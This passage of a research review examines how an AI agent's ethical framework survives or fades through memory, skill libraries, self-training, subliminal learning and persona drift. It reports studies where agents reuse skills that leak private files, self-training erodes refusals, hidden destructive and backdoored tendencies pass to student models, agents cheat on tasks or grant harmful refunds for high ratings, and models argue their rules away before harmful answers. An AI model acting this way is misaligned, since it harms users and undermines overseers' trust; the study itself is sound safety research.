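Here $q$ is the chance that the model draws on records influenced by a flagged rule, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is then also flagged, and $\eta$ is the chance that the harness stores it. If the flagged rules are those that recommend silence about billing errors, and $q$, $\alpha$ and $\eta$ have the invented values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a distillation step would add another such rule 24% of the time. Excluding the affected records reduces $q$, and stricter criteria for storing rules reduce $\eta$. Deleting the original rule changes neither the records nor any rules already derived from it.

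An ethical habit might carry over into new skills more reliably than an error, because a faulty rule for heating an egg eventually makes a task fail, while a rule to stay silent may never lower the agent's measured success. But the model has to interpret the records each time it distils them, and its default values may lead it to a different rule.

That interpretation would matter more if the agents discarded guidance after using it. With the framework prompt still in place, the utilitarian and deontological agents would each write new guidance based on their own framework, so they could continue to differ without any stored rules. If the hospital removed the prompt, a model with no assigned framework would reinterpret the old records for every task. The records could still carry some of the difference, but no earlier rules would remain to preserve it.

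### Useful skills with a harmful step

An agent's skill library can also cause harm in tasks where nobody asks for anything harmful. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this skill misevolution in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside server, and to save it as the team's standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent retrieves the skill and sends the files again.

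Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, three blocks of malicious tasks alternated with three blocks of related harmless ones, and the last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session. The researchers cleared everything except the skill library between tasks. They tested four agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, with several methods of writing skills, in 21 combinations. All ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

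Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved such skills in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. Agents that could not write skills caused almost no harm. Replacing the earlier malicious tasks with harmless ones cut the average rate of harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%, which is good evidence that the malicious tasks were responsible.

The rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the benchmark from three patterns that had already produced the failure in trials. One method, EvoSkill, led to harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks, depending on the agent, while another, SkillOpt, led to none. On OpenClaw, SkillOpt wrote very broad unsafe skills, but the agent never retrieved them. Likewise, a purchasing agent could have a utilitarian rule in its skill library without the rule affecting its behaviour.

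The order of tasks affected harm more during learning than in the new session. In two combinations that the researchers examined more closely, agents caused harm in 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks when the malicious tasks came first and in 19.8% when they came last, but harm in the new session was similar either way. In Page's terms, this is clearer evidence that outcomes depend on history than that the long-run result depends on it.

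As a remedy, Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, a critic model marks unsafe passages, and a second model deletes or narrows them without adding text. The system also tracks what happens when agents use each skill and retires those linked to harm. With two skill-writing methods on OpenClaw, the changes had these average effects:

| Version | Harm in the new session (%) | New-session tasks completed (%) |
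|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Same controls, guided only by task success | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve with extra checks on usefulness | 5.3 | 52.0 |

At the hospital, a safety critic would probably flag concealing a debt but not honest reporting, so it would remove more from the utilitarian agent's library than from the deontological agent's. The two would become more alike. The second model can't add text, so it couldn't restore a reason that an earlier summary had dropped. The version guided only by task success wouldn't flag concealment unless it made tasks fail.

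### Lessons from an unlucky result

The instructions for writing a skill can lead a model to base a rule on bad luck. In Nakayashiki's tool-choice experiment, lessons from an unlucky failure steered some models away from the more reliable tool. The lessons came from an instruction in ReasoningBank, a published memory system that handles successes and failures separately. After a failure, the model has to reflect on why the attempt failed and suggest ways to prevent a repeat, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong.

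One lesson written by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max sensibly advised switching to the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. A fresh session of the same model ignored that condition and used the advice to choose its first tool for the next run. Qwen chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs after an unlucky failure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never did, and one of Claude's lessons explained that a single failure was to be expected.

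The lesson had this effect only when the prompt also reported that the previous run had failed. When the prompt reported a success instead, the same lessons led to the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. Nakayashiki did not test a memory that recorded the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from the repeated mention of the failure.

Two changes to the writing instruction reduced the average rate of worse choices after an unlucky failure, which was 11.6% with the original instruction. Adding a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction for both successes and failures, with the option of recommending no change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, which chose the worse tool in 16.9% of runs with the original instruction, 18.4% with the note and 15.2% with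 the neutral version. The changes might also stop agents from learning that a tool has really broken, which the experiment didn't test because all its failures were due to chance.

The deontological agent's honest report led to a frozen account, so an instruction to prevent future failures encourages it to write the rule "ask management before reporting". A deontologist has no reason to adopt this rule, because the report was right when the agent made it. A utilitarian who judges acts by their expected results would adopt it only if the freeze made future freezes seem more likely. Either change to the instruction should therefore keep copies of the same agent more alike, so that the framework accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences.

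Chance can also affect results through the order of tasks. When *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested agents that learn through written memory, shuffling the tasks turned an expected gain of 1.5% into a loss of 4.5%.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each lesson as a hypothesis to test. The model must write it in four parts:

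$$h = (c_h, b_h, e_h, v_h)$$

These are the condition for using the lesson, the change in behaviour, the expected effect, and a verifier that can score the result. The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on about 40 cases. Eight are cases where it should help, 16 are designed to expose overgeneralisation, and 16 are tasks the agent could already do. The harness stores the lesson only if

$$\hat{G} \geq 0.03, \qquad \hat{P}_{\text{fail}} \leq 0.05, \qquad \hat{D}_{\text{reg}} \leq 0.01$$

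$\hat{G}$ is the average gain on the cases the lesson should help, $\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}$ is the failure rate on the cases designed to expose overgeneralisation, and $\hat{D}_{\text{reg}}$ is the average loss on familiar tasks. If a lesson helps but fails in an identifiable set of situations, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and tests it again.

In one run, the system admitted 104 of 380 proposed lessons and rejected 101 others that had passed the test for usefulness. Those rejected lessons failed 22.8% of the overgeneralisation tests, compared with 1.3% for the admitted ones. Many lessons that help with similar tasks are therefore unsafe as general rules. Removing the overgeneralisation tests raised the share of harmful updates from 3.6% to 10.6%.

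A test of this kind could show that the utilitarian agent's rule, "report under-billing", is missing a condition. The rule would go further than the agent's framework supports if applied to a supplier that doesn't audit, so the system could restore the reference to audits. The tests on familiar tasks would protect established conduct, including the deontological agent's habit of reporting.

All of this depends on the verifier, however. Tang and colleagues used tasks whose results software can check, such as changes to a database. A check on whether the hospital paid its debts would reject the utilitarian exception, and a check on how much it saved would reject honest reports. If both agents faced the same check, testing would push them towards the ethical framework that check favoured. Preserving their differences would require a separate verifier for each framework, and it is hard to see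 how software could check whether an agent had responded well to a worried clerk.

A language model's judgement can replace the verifier, but it is less reliable. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, this change lowered success on web tasks from 39.8% to 36.7%. For ethical lessons, the judgements would also reflect the model's own moral leanings.

### Protected principles and permanent records

Memory governance sets rules for what an agent may write, change and retrieve. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining an editable memory with a permanent log of what happened. The system would periodically correct the memory against the log. This would prevent a remark such as "I like mild spicy food" from turning into a love of very spicy food over several rounds of summarising.

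If each memory update adds an error of up to $\epsilon$, the total error after $T$ updates can grow in proportion to $T\epsilon$. Lam and colleagues argue that correcting the memory every $N$ updates keeps the total error in proportion to $N\epsilon$, however long the agent runs. Their proof assumes that each correction removes nearly all the accumulated error, which is the hardest part in practice. They did not test the design experimentally.

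To help preserve an ethical framework, the log would have to include the agent's reasons as well as its payments.

The design also protects a set of core facts, $M_{\text{core}}$. It rejects any proposed update $\Delta M$ that contradicts them:

$$\Delta M \wedge M_{\text{core}} \models \bot$$

The hospital could add ethical principles to this protected set, but the check would probably preserve some frameworks better than others. "Pay every debt in full" contradicts a new rule to accept low bills, so the system would reject that rule. "Do whatever produces the most good" doesn't logically contradict "report every billing error". Whether they conflict depends on audits, suppliers' finances and what the hospital does with the money, so the utilitarian agent could gradually acquire deontological habits without failing the check.

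Lam and colleagues warn that strict checks may also block legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. If the hospital and its suppliers agreed to ignore discrepancies under €50, the checks might keep the new policy out of the deontological agent's memory because it contradicts the protected rule to pay every debt in full.

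## Training on the agent's own output

Memories and skills sit outside the model, so an engineer can delete them. If the hospital also uses its agent's past work as training data, behaviour that began with a framework prompt can enter the model's weights. The process has four steps:

1. The agent works for a month under the deontological prompt.
2. The harness keeps the outputs that pass a filter, such as invoices that closed without complaint.
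3. Engineers remove the prompt from these examples and fine-tune the model on the rest.
4. The retrained model handles the next month's invoices, and the process repeats.

Del Pinal and colleagues also removed the framework text before training, but a larger model had written their examples, whereas in self-training the model learns from its own answers.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Researchers call the third step context distillation. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used it as one of three stages in training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a short constitution. The model answered questions with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers kept the answers and reasoning that were consistent with the constitution, then trained the model on them with the constitution removed from the instructions. Two of the five rules were arbitrary preferences,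 for six listed cheeses and for America, which made them easy to track. After all three stages, the models almost always picked a listed cheese and an American company, which the original model rarely did.

In the version that Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, propose, the model in training (the student) writes an answer without the prompt, and a teacher model that sees the prompt assesses each word. Training minimises

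$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(S_t \,\|\, T_t)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the student's answer. For word $t$, $S_t$ is the student's set of probabilities, $T_t$ is the prompted teacher's, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and answers. In the older method, which *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) also formalises, the prompted teacher writes the answer, so the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

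On medical questions, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% without a prompt, 66.4% with one written for the task, and 76.3% after distillation, with the prompt removed. This training can evidently strengthen a prompt's effect as well as preserve it.

Ye and colleagues also distilled an agent's notes. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, a small model succeeded 6.3% of the time without notes, 20.2% with notes from earlier games in its context, and 26.5% after training on them. When the researchers chose the notes that had led to the most wins, success rose to 31.4% with the notes in context and 38.3% after training. They did not distil an ethical framework, and moral choices have no comparable count of wins for selecting notes.

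### What the filter keeps

The filter can matter more than the starting framework. Suppose an agent reports a share $x$ of unaudited billing errors, and the filter keeps a report with probability $r$ and a silent payment with probability $s$. If the retrained model reproduces the mix of choices in the kept examples, its new share is

$$x' = \frac{rx}{rx + s(1-x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{r}{s}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}$$

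Each round multiplies the odds of reporting by $r/s$. The table uses invented starting rates of 90% and 50% and a filter that rewards savings, which makes silent payments twice as likely to survive as reports. It also assumes that nobody restores the prompts between rounds.

| Rounds of training | Deontological agent reports (%) | Utilitarian agent reports (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
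| 1 | 81.8 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 20.0 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 36.0 | 5.9 | 30.1 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

A researcher would report amplification if the experiment stopped after two rounds, but almost complete wash-out if it continued to the eighth. If each agent's outputs instead went through a filter based on its own framework, with the same two-to-one preference for the act that framework favours, the gap would reach about 77 points after two rounds. A filter that ignored the choice would leave the average gap at 40 points.

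Training can produce bad behaviour even when every example has been checked for bad conduct. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. The models had carried behaviour that was right in one context into another where it was wrong. Most of the hospital's invoices are correct and should be paid as billed under any framework, but a model trained on thousands of these payments might learn to pay every invoice as billed, including the one for 120 boxes.

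### Your Agent May Misevolve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how self-improvement changes an agent's behaviour. It compares how safe agents were before and after they changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

The researchers examined three published systems to study changes to an agent's weights. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems and solves them, and software checks the answers. AgentGen generates environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on them. SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and builds its own curriculum by finding its recent failures and setting itself harder tasks.

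The table shows the four Absolute-Zero models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The first three columns give the percentage of safe answers on collections of harmful requests, and the last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
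| Base 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell, although the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. AgentGen's 70-billion-parameter Llama model also became less safe. SEAgent completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after training, up from 39.5%. Its rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on fake "prove you are human" checks.

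Shao and colleagues trained two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the 7B base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

These results show that self-training on narrow tasks can erode behaviour that nobody meant to change. They are weaker evidence that the self-generated data caused this, because Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model on coding problems written by people. Base models have also had little safety training to lose. The loss of refusals is a concern mainly for deontological agents, which differ from others largely in what they decline to do.

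Changes outside the weights could be more abrupt. A customer-service agent that stored its past cases behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then abruptly stopped doing so around round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented histories of this kind. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the customer or the business, which they never did without the histories. Telling the models to treat memories as references and not rules reduced the rate to 51.4%. In a coding agent, strategies distilled from ordinary programming work lowered the refusal rate for malicious requests from 99.4% to 54.4%.

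Tools and workflows brought similar problems, though none of the agents' designers had asked for less caution. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a security-sensitive one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents adapted software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, even the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. Another system optimised its own workflow for coding and settled on generating three answers and picking one. Its refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because it picked answers for their detail and the harmful ones were often the most detailed.

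### Traits with no visible sign

Training can also pass on a trait that never appears in the examples. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, fine-tune a student model on the rest without the prompt, and ask the student to name its favourite animal.

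The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a Qwen model chose the cat in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal.

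Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models. An agent that trains on its own output is both teacher and student, so the two always come from the same model.

Other conditions are harder to meet. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt but in only 12.9% with no prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*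 (2026) found transfer of animal preferences in all eight kinds of training task it tested. The effect seems to be common in the usual experimental set-up but easily lost when the set-up changes.

### Hidden traits in agents' actions

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a tendency to take certain actions could pass in the same way. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion or a similar act and trained a student on the rest. In ambiguous cases, where archiving or flagging would also have worked, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

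Part of this increase came from the style of the plans. A control student learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks in the same terse format, but with reversible actions. This student chose destructive actions 6.9% of the time. In another test, agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect. The biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

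Results varied widely between training runs. The three students behind the 35.5% average scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A Qwen student trained on a Llama teacher's plans averaged 25.5% over three runs, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen. But one of those runs scored 3.6%, so this is only weak evidence that habits can pass between model families.

A second model inspected 1,200 plans for hidden destructive intent and found only one more to remove. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the trait. The filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so one possibility is that the selection of remaining tasks conveyed information.

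### Whether a framework could pass unseen

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an ethical framework can be passed on through subliminal learning. The closest evidence suggests that biases set by a simple prompt transfer poorly. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a prompted preference for a single thing transferred meaningfully in only one of four models, and a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans", did not transfer at all. An ethical framework is more complex than either, because it relates many kinds of facts to many kinds of acts.

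A utilitarian agent's conduct is also conditional, since it reports errors at suppliers that audit and stays silent about errors at those that don't. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit this behaviour, but the teacher had learned it only weakly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) did transfer. It also reports transfer of a tendency to cheat on agent tasks, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

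Part of a framework might transfer more easily than the whole. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits and found that related ones transfer in clusters. A model trained on the utilitarian agent's output might therefore pick up a general preference for savings or flexibility about rules without the principle that connects them.

A test would need few resources. Researchers could give copies of a model utilitarian, deontological or neutral prompts, have them process error-free invoices, strip out all written reasons, and train a fresh copy on each set of remaining actions. If the fresh copies then differed in how they handled unaudited errors, filtering out moral language would not be enough to keep a framework from passing into the next version of the agent.

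### Later training that reverses a value

Once a framework is in the weights, further training can strengthen it, leave it unchanged or remove it. Much depends on how clearly the new examples favour a different value. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration through two common stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations set the stances quickly. In one Llama model, it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training.

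The next stage, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed much less. The two answers in standard datasets tend to differ in style rather than values. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They then built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred answers matched the model's existing leaning, a method called DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another method, PPO, left support unchanged, probably because it penalises movement away from the starting model.

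A few conflicting examples may be enough to stop a model from acting on principles it learned earlier. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

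The same situation arises with the audited and unaudited invoices. Nearly all of a month's records could fit either framework, and a handful of unaudited errors might decide what the model learns if the filter counts a payment as successful whenever nobody objects. The deontological agent could then keep explaining why debts are binding while paying the lower amount.

Khursheed and colleagues applied stronger pressure by using reinforcement learning to reward their constitution-trained models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the constitution-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. The delay was about as large in models trained without the rule against harm, so the rule itself did not cause it.

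The constitution most clearly affected the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. An agent that no longer follows a duty from its trained framework could likewise still reason about that duty to find excuses for breaking it.

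Values lasted better in behaviour that the new training did not reward. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on a set of unrelated written tasks. The preference for the listed cheeses also mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when the later training did not oppose it.

Giving reasons for the rules offered little protection. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and one derived them from American interests. The three versions held up about equally well, though each had only one initial training run. Loyalty to a country is also an odd reason for honesty, and a fuller ethical theory might protect better.

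Unrelated training can also weaken a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught one model compassion for animals through documents and another through questions and answers. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the first model scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training, they scored 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The first model's advantage had gone, partly because the second had improved. The documents contained far more text about compassion than the questions and answers did, so the experiment doesn't show that the document format caused the initial gap. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from a model's original training is much more robust.

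Some trained values do last. Khursheed and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later training on other skills. They suggest that it lasted because the later training did not reward scheming. If the hospital wanted its deontological agent to keep its framework, it would therefore have to stop rewarding silence and include training examples in which the agent reported unaudited errors. Adding questions about honesty might not help. When Khursheed and colleagues mixed questions about their constitution into the training that rewarded cheating, the models' answers followed the constitution, but the models cheated just as much on the coding tasks.

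## The pull back to the model's default character

An agent whose ethical framework has lost its influence may fall back on the model's default character. A utilitarian agent and a deontological agent that run on the same model would then end up acting alike, even if neither had learned anything from its work. This could happen because developers train a model to play one particular character, and because a prompt loses influence as more text follows it.

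### One character among many

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the default character in the internal activity of three open models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They averaged the activity for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

In all three models, the main direction ran from theatrical or fantastical characters at one end to reviewers, consultants and analysts at the other. The default character was almost at the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the other directions the researchers checked. When they pushed a model's activity away from the consultants' end, it took on other identities more readily. They conclude that training steers models towards this region but "only loosely tethers them to it".

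Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models close to their default, while conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. A purchasing agent does mostly bounded tasks, so this work may keep it closer to its default than to an assigned framework. But the axis measures how much a character resembles an assistant, not which ethical theory it follows, so a utilitarian and a deontologist could have the same position on it.

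### Why a prompt loses influence

A language model uses attention to weigh earlier text when it produces the next token. If it attended equally to every token, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ more would receive $P/(P+t)$ of the attention. A 300-token framework prompt would then receive 10% of the attention after 2,700 tokens of work and 1% after 29,700.

In a real model, attention to the system prompt declines less evenly. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracks one attention component of Meta's LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. That component's attention to the prompt dropped sharply at each new turn and stayed roughly level within turns.

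Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal activity. He gave a model two different prompts, $x$ and $x'$, followed each with the same human-written passage $c$, and compared the activity $h$ at a point $t$ tokens into the passage:

$$\delta(t) = \lVert h(x' \circ c,\, t) - h(x \circ c,\, t) \rVert \;\propto\; t^{-\alpha}$$

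In trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.6, the difference falls to a quarter of its size when the passage is ten times longer, and to 6% when it is a hundred times longer. The difference between two unrelated prompts faded at about the same rate as the difference between two prompts that varied by one word. A more distinctive framework prompt might therefore have a larger effect at first, but one that fades just as quickly.

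Xiang tested small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on passages of up to about 2,000 tokens. Using a shared passage also removes an important way for a framework to persist. In real work, a deontological prompt changes what the agent writes, and that text then influences what it writes next. As a session grows, the framework's persistence depends more on the agent's own earlier text. That text may reflect little of the framework after fifty routine invoices that an agent with a different framework would have handled identically.

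In the simple model of two competing pulls, a prompt as strong as the default kept the agents permanently 0.20 apart. If the prompt weakened to a quarter of that strength, the gap would settle at 0.08, even with the prompt still in place. A harness that starts a fresh context for each invoice would avoid most of this weakening.

### Characters that fade into the default

The clearest evidence that agents return to the default comes from models playing fictional characters. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds, with the persona in the system prompt throughout. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and made ordinary requests in others, such as for a shortbread recipe.

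The models became less faithful to their characters in both kinds of dialogue, and the decline was steeper with ordinary requests. Their answers to a personality test moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. By the end, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the model with a persona from the one without. The decline was smaller in larger models, but it occurred even in the largest.

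When playing a character, the models were also more likely at first to answer harmful requests, but they refused more often as the conversation went on, approaching their refusal rate without a persona. Google's Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, initially gave advice on how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds.

This wash-out happened with the prompt still in place, though many distinguishing patterns remained. An ethical framework might fade more slowly than Lestat's personality because it applies directly to the agent's work. Or it might fade faster because it lacks the distinctive voice and life story that can help a model stay in character.

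### The default's own ethics

If two agents converge on the default, its ethics determine the ethics they end up with. The helpful-only model and the small Qwen model in the training experiments leaned towards virtue ethics, but the most detailed study of default moral reasoning covers only consequentialism and deontology. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Another model sorted the models' reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The main measure is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, and runs from −1 to +1.

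The average was 0.23 when models decided first and explained afterwards, but only 0.05 when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues describe reasoning before a decision as mostly deontological, although 0.05 is almost an even split. Reasoning first also raised the models' score for saving the larger group from 0.64 to 0.79 out of 1. When the models reasoned first, they therefore gave more deontological reasons while more often making the choice a utilitarian would usually prefer.

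Models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological reasons when the groups were equal. This contrast was stronger in more capable models. The default thus seems to be a mixture of the two that varies with the case. Some of the labels are debatable. Saving the vulnerable counts as deontological, for example, though a care ethicist or a utilitarian could give the same reason.

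The researchers compared four models before and after preference training with DPO. The measure fell by 0.05 to 0.15 in the three larger models, a shift towards deontology, and rose by 0.07 in the smallest. All four became more likely to save the larger group. Separately, five of six models trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than their ordinary counterparts.

These comparisons involve few models, but they suggest that the default character results from training choices. If the hospital moves its agents to a new model, both may start drifting towards a different default.

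### Losing a persona and losing the default

Researchers use "persona drift" for two different changes. One is losing an assigned persona and returning to the model's default, as when a model told to play Lestat starts to sound like an ordinary assistant. The other is moving away from the default, as when an ordinary assistant starts to express personal tastes.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured movement away from the default, using 57 real sessions of coding and other work with AI agents. They copied the context at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model in its default character tends to say that it has no preferences. After a long session, it might answer "Python". A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the researchers subtracted the score after real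 work from the score after meaningless filler of the same length:

$$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{real}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the real work, not just the length of the context, moved the model away from its default. On one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points. The average shift was 0.83 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. All 23 models read a transcript that Claude produced, so the figures partly measure how readily a model picks up another model's manner.

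The shift appeared early and did not build up steadily. Compaction, in which the harness replaces older context with a summary, did not reset it. The average change across 169 compactions was −0.03 points, too small to matter by the researchers' standard. Extracts from unrelated sessions caused similar shifts, so the cause seems to be agentic work in general rather than the details of one project.

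The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge scored Claude Sonnet 5's average shift at only 0.165 points. Judges from five model families disagreed even about the direction of the shift, but they agreed that some models drifted more than others. A separate count of features such as hedging and answer length also showed a change in one long session.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models near their default. This may be because one study measured internal activity and the other measured answers to personal questions. A model could stay close to the consultants' end of the axis while becoming more willing to name a favourite language.

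The coding sessions suggest that agents with different ethical frameworks could become more alike without returning to the default, because two agents that do the same work might both pick up the manner it encourages. To distinguish this from a return to the default, researchers would need to compare each agent with its starting point, with the other agent and with a fresh model that has no framework.

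### An identity that switches

The agent Paul could return to the default more abruptly, losing its persona after a single automated check-in. When Fraile Navarro kept the persona prompt present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When the prompt was absent after the first turn, 37 of 40 failed. Increasing the number of check-ins from one to 15 made no clear difference, so the loss looks more sudden than gradual.

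In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, contradicting the agent restored normal conversation. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 recovered agents from this and related tests who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the prompt. He distinguishes a represented identity, which the model has information about, from an enacted one, which it speaks as.

The same distinction could apply to ethics. An agent might find its old deontological reasoning in its history and explain it accurately, but still decide the next case by the model's default. Giving the agent a billing error that no one will audit might reveal the change, but asking it to describe its framework would not.

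The results also suggest that models keep an assigned name more easily than an assigned manner. They kept the name Paul whenever the prompt was present, but gradually lost the manner of fictional characters even under a permanent prompt, though over much longer dialogues. An agent may therefore still call itself deontological after months of work even though it no longer acts that way.

### Opposing roles, similar endings

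In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing in favour and one against. They converted each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and removed the effect of the topic.

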